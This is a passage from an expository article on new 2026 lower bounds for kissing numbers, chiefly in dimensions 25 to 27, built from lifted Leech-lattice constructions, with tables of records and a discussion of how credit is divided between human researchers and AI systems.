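| Left in the Leech layer | 194,080 | 194,576 |
| Lifted | 5,952 | 5,952 |
| Auxiliary | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 200,044 | 200,540 |

Both versions have the same number of lifted spheres, but the four triangles need one fewer block, so 496 more vectors stay in the layer.

The regrouping disproves Ma and colleagues' suggestion that their assembly was the best of its kind. It gains far more than the two spheres that Takhanov and Yun added to that assembly.

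Yang and colleagues proved that 200,540 is the limit for these twelve directions if no direction carries more than 496 lifted Leech vectors. Each Leech vector can have at most three lifted copies. Replacing a vector with m copies adds m − 1 spheres, which is at most two thirds of m. Twelve directions with 496 copies each hold 5,952 copies, so the gain is at most 3,968. A larger total therefore needs more spheres in each direction, or spheres of another kind.

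### Two layers in dimension 27

A contributor named Lindow submitted an arrangement of 201,566 spheres to a public repository, and Qiushi Engine added one more sphere. In the current arrangement, the lifted spheres form two layers at different heights.

The first layer keeps the four triangles and the usual height of 1/√3, but the lifted vectors no longer have to be Leech vectors. There are 2,258 lifted vectors of two kinds, an average of 564.5 per triangle, compared with 496 for PackingStar.

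Of these, 2,090 each start from a Leech vector in a ring, as in dimension 25, but slide further out, to 75.5 degrees from the ring's centre. At that distance, two vectors from the same ring have cosine at most 1/16 + 15/16 × 1/5 = 1/4, the limit for vectors lifted along the same triangle. Each of the 2,090 displaces one Leech vector and gives three lifted spheres.

The other 168 vectors point in the direction of the lattice's next-shortest vectors. The cosine between such a direction and any Leech vector is at most √(3/8), and lifting reduces this to √(2/3) × √(3/8) = 1/2. Each of these 168 vectors therefore adds three spheres without displacing any existing ones. Cohn and colleagues used such directions in their first improvement of 2011, before they turned to blocks, and the new first layer combines the two approaches.

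With the twelve auxiliary spheres, the first layer gives

196,560 − 2,090 + 3 × 2,258 + 12 = 201,256.

The second layer also uses Leech vectors, replacing each chosen vector with two copies at height 1/2, in opposite directions along one of the three extra coordinate axes. Each axis is 45 degrees from the nearest directions of the first layer, which leaves room for the new vectors to be far enough from that layer. Chosen vectors assigned to the same axis must have cosine at most 1/4 with one another. Those assigned to different axes need no further condition, because any two Leech vectors are far enough apart.

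Choosing the second layer is then a graph problem. Take all the Leech vectors that are still available, join two of them if their cosine is above 1/4, and look for the largest selection that splits into three sets with no joined pair inside any set. Lindow's selection has 310 vectors. Qiushi Engine found one with 311, divided 105, 103 and 103 among the three axes. The full count is:

| Part | Calculation | Spheres |
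|---|---|---|
| Left in the Leech layer | 196,560 − 2,090 − 311 | 194,159 |
| First lifted layer | 3 × 2,258 | 6,774 |
| Second lifted layer | 2 × 311 | 622 |
| Auxiliary | | 12 |
| Total | | 201,567 |

With 310 vectors in the second layer, the same calculation gives Lindow's bound of 201,566. This is 1,523 higher than PackingStar's bound, which was 68 higher than the one before it.

### What the first layer gives in dimension 26

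The same vectors also improve on Takhanov and Yun's bound of 198,552 in dimension 26. In dimension 27, the four triangles of the first layer together gain 3 × 2,258 − 2,090 = 4,684 spheres, so the best two gain at least half of that, 2,342.

In dimension 26 the six directions of the hexagon split into two triangles, so these two sets of vectors can be lifted there. They meet the usual conditions, with cosine at most 1/4 within a triangle and at most 1/2 between triangles. The six usual auxiliary spheres fit as well. Hence

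K(26) ≥ 196,560 + 2,342 + 6 = 198,908,

which is 356 more than Takhanov and Yun's bound. The argument doesn't carry over to dimensions 28 to 31, because those need at least eight triangles to compete and Lindow's first layer fills only four.

### The seven bounds after a year

People often publish new arrangements in repositories first, and some of these reach Cohn's record table or a paper only later. The latest bounds with a documented source are:

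| Dimension | PackingStar, November 2025 | Later bound | Difference | Set by | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 197,056 | 197,580 | 524 | Yang and colleagues (Qiushi Engine) | 25 September 2026 |
| 26 | 198,550 | 198,552 | 2 | Takhanov and Yun | 23 September 2026 |
| 27 | 200,044 | 201,567 | 1,523 | Yang and colleagues (Qiushi Engine) | 25 September 2026 |
| 28 | 204,520 | 204,522 | 2 | Takhanov and Yun | 23 September 2026 |
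| 29 | 209,496 | 209,497 | 1 | Takhanov and Yun | 23 September 2026 |
| 30 | 220,440 | 220,442 | 2 | Takhanov and Yun | 23 September 2026 |
| 31 | 238,350 | 238,354 | 4 | Takhanov and Yun | 23 September 2026 |

None of PackingStar's seven bounds lasted a year. The five entries by Takhanov and Yun are the least secure. The one in dimension 26 is already too low by the argument above, and someone may have beaten the others in October or November. All five still use straight lifting with a final rotation. In the two dimensions where people are known to have tried sideways shifts, the gains were hundreds of times larger than those from rotation.

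Only some of these arrangements reuse PackingStar's 496-vector blocks. Takhanov and Yun used them in all seven dimensions, and Yang and colleagues used them for the 200,540 spheres in dimension 27. The current record arrangements in dimensions 25 and 27 were made by lifting other vectors.

### Dimensions 11 to 21

Five lower dimensions have new bounds too:

| Dimension | November 2025 | 2026 | Gain | Gain in per cent | Credited to |
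|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 593 | 604 | 11 | 1.9 | AI agents on EinsteinArena |
| 12 | 840 | 841 | 1 | 0.1 | Takhanov and colleagues |
| 18 | 7,654 | 8,358 | 704 | 9.2 | Kravatskiy |
| 19 | 11,692 | 12,460 | 768 | 6.6 | Felpix Studios |
| 21 | 29,768 | 31,560 | 1,792 | 6.0 | Felpix Studios |

AI agents hold the record in dimension 11, with 604 spheres. They improved on AlphaEvolve's 593 by working together on EinsteinArena, a platform where autonomous agents submit solutions and build on one another's intermediate results. Agents in the Station, another multi-agent environment, later produced exact versions of arrangements with 604 spheres, along with theorems about their structure.

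People found the 841st sphere in dimension 12, using numerical optimisation they designed themselves. In most known arrangements of 840 spheres, 720 vectors have nonzero entries in both halves of the 12 coordinates, and 60 lie wholly in each half. In *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12*, Takhanov, Assylbekov and Yun (2026) kept the 720 fixed and looked for other ways to place the 60 in each half. In every solution their program found, 12 of the 60 were the coordinate vectors and their opposites. The other 48 could vary continuously, so there are infinitely many different arrangements of 840 spheres.

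They therefore began a second search, for a larger arrangement, from arrangements with this structure. Starting from random positions would have made no use of what was known about the 840-sphere arrangements. They treated 841 points as charges that repel one another, and the points settled into a position in which no two were less than 60 degrees apart.

Dimension 18, where Cohn and Li were least confident in their own arrangement, has since had the largest percentage gain of the five dimensions in the table. In dimension 19, Takhanov and Yun credit Ho with an intermediate bound of 11,948. Felpix Studios, which published its results in a code repository, then added another 512 spheres. The bounds in dimensions 17 and 20 are still Cohn and Li's.

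In 2026, the lower bound rose in twelve of the 31 dimensions below 32, counting dimensions 25 to 31. The seven earlier works from 1982 to 2025 had raised it in sixteen dimensions. Several of the new gains are tiny, though, and in dimensions 12 and 29 the bound rose by only one sphere.

### Dimension 32 and above

Higher up, records fell even faster. The construction that Edel, Rains and Sloane published in 1998 has three families of vectors, much like the Leech arrangement. In dimension 32 the first has 131,072 vectors and the last has 1,984. The middle family has 128 vectors for every string in a code whose strings have eight ones each and differ pairwise in at least eight places. Edel and colleagues had a code with 1,117 strings, for a total of

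131,072 + 128 × 1,117 + 1,984 = 276,032.

They expected others to beat their bounds soon, because the available codes were weak. In 2026 several people and AI systems searched for better codes, and each additional string added 128 spheres. Qiushi Engine reached 347,584 in September. Lin (2026), in *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32–35 and 37–39*, reached 352,320 in October with a code of 1,713 strings. In dimension 33 the record was broken twice within four weeks. It rose from Qiushi Engine's 363,968 to 364,736, which follows from a code by a contributor called Pliny the Liberator, and then to Lin's 370,240.

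In dimension 38, Kravatskiy took the lifting construction to its limit. Ganzhinov's arrangement in dimension 14 supplies 1,932 directions, which split into 644 triangles. That is enough to lift every Leech vector and leave the original layer empty:

3 × 196,560 + 1,932 = 591,612.

The last term counts the auxiliary spheres. Qiushi Engine then put 288 spheres into the empty layer, using next-shortest vectors of the Leech lattice. Lin put in 13,710 of the same kind, which raised the bound to 605,322.

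In November, Kamenetsky improved all the bounds from dimension 49 to 61 by between 232 and 159,220 spheres. The construction applies Qiushi Engine's lifting along opposite pairs at height 1/2 to the shortest vectors of a lattice in dimension 48. Kamenetsky enlarged the sets and chose them to overlap less.

### People, AI agents or both

Lin's bounds in dimensions 32 to 35 and 37 to 39 are joint work with an AI coding assistant, Claude Opus 5.5. Lin is the paper's only human author, but a statement at the end credits the assistant with much of the research. The assistant proposed and programmed the most effective search methods, ran them on Lin's computers, found and proved a lemma about dimension 38, and drafted the paper. Lin chose the problems, directed the work, suggested passing improved codes on to neighbouring dimensions, and reviewed the results.

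Yang and colleagues describe a different division of work, attributing the searches, mathematical analysis and verification to Qiushi Engine, which set nineteen new bounds between dimensions 25 and 55. In several dimensions, however, the engine started from arrangements that others had made public. It used Kravatskiy's data in dimension 25 and Lindow's in dimension 27, and improved each by one sphere.

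The results of Kravatskiy, Lindow, Ho and Felpix Studios are credited only to a person or a group. Given Lin's account, such a credit is weak evidence that people did the searching. The clearest cases are dimension 11, where AI agents found the 604 spheres, and dimension 12, where people found the 841st sphere.

Improvements came quickly in large part because researchers shared their data. Qiushi Engine and then Lin built on Kravatskiy's arrangement in dimension 38 within about a month, since each could download the previous arrangement, check it and start from there. Takhanov and Yun could likewise start from PackingStar's published blocks. In earlier decades, improvements to a construction usually came years apart. Kallal, Kan and Wang's larger block came five years after the paper that introduced blocks, and PackingStar's came nine years after theirs.
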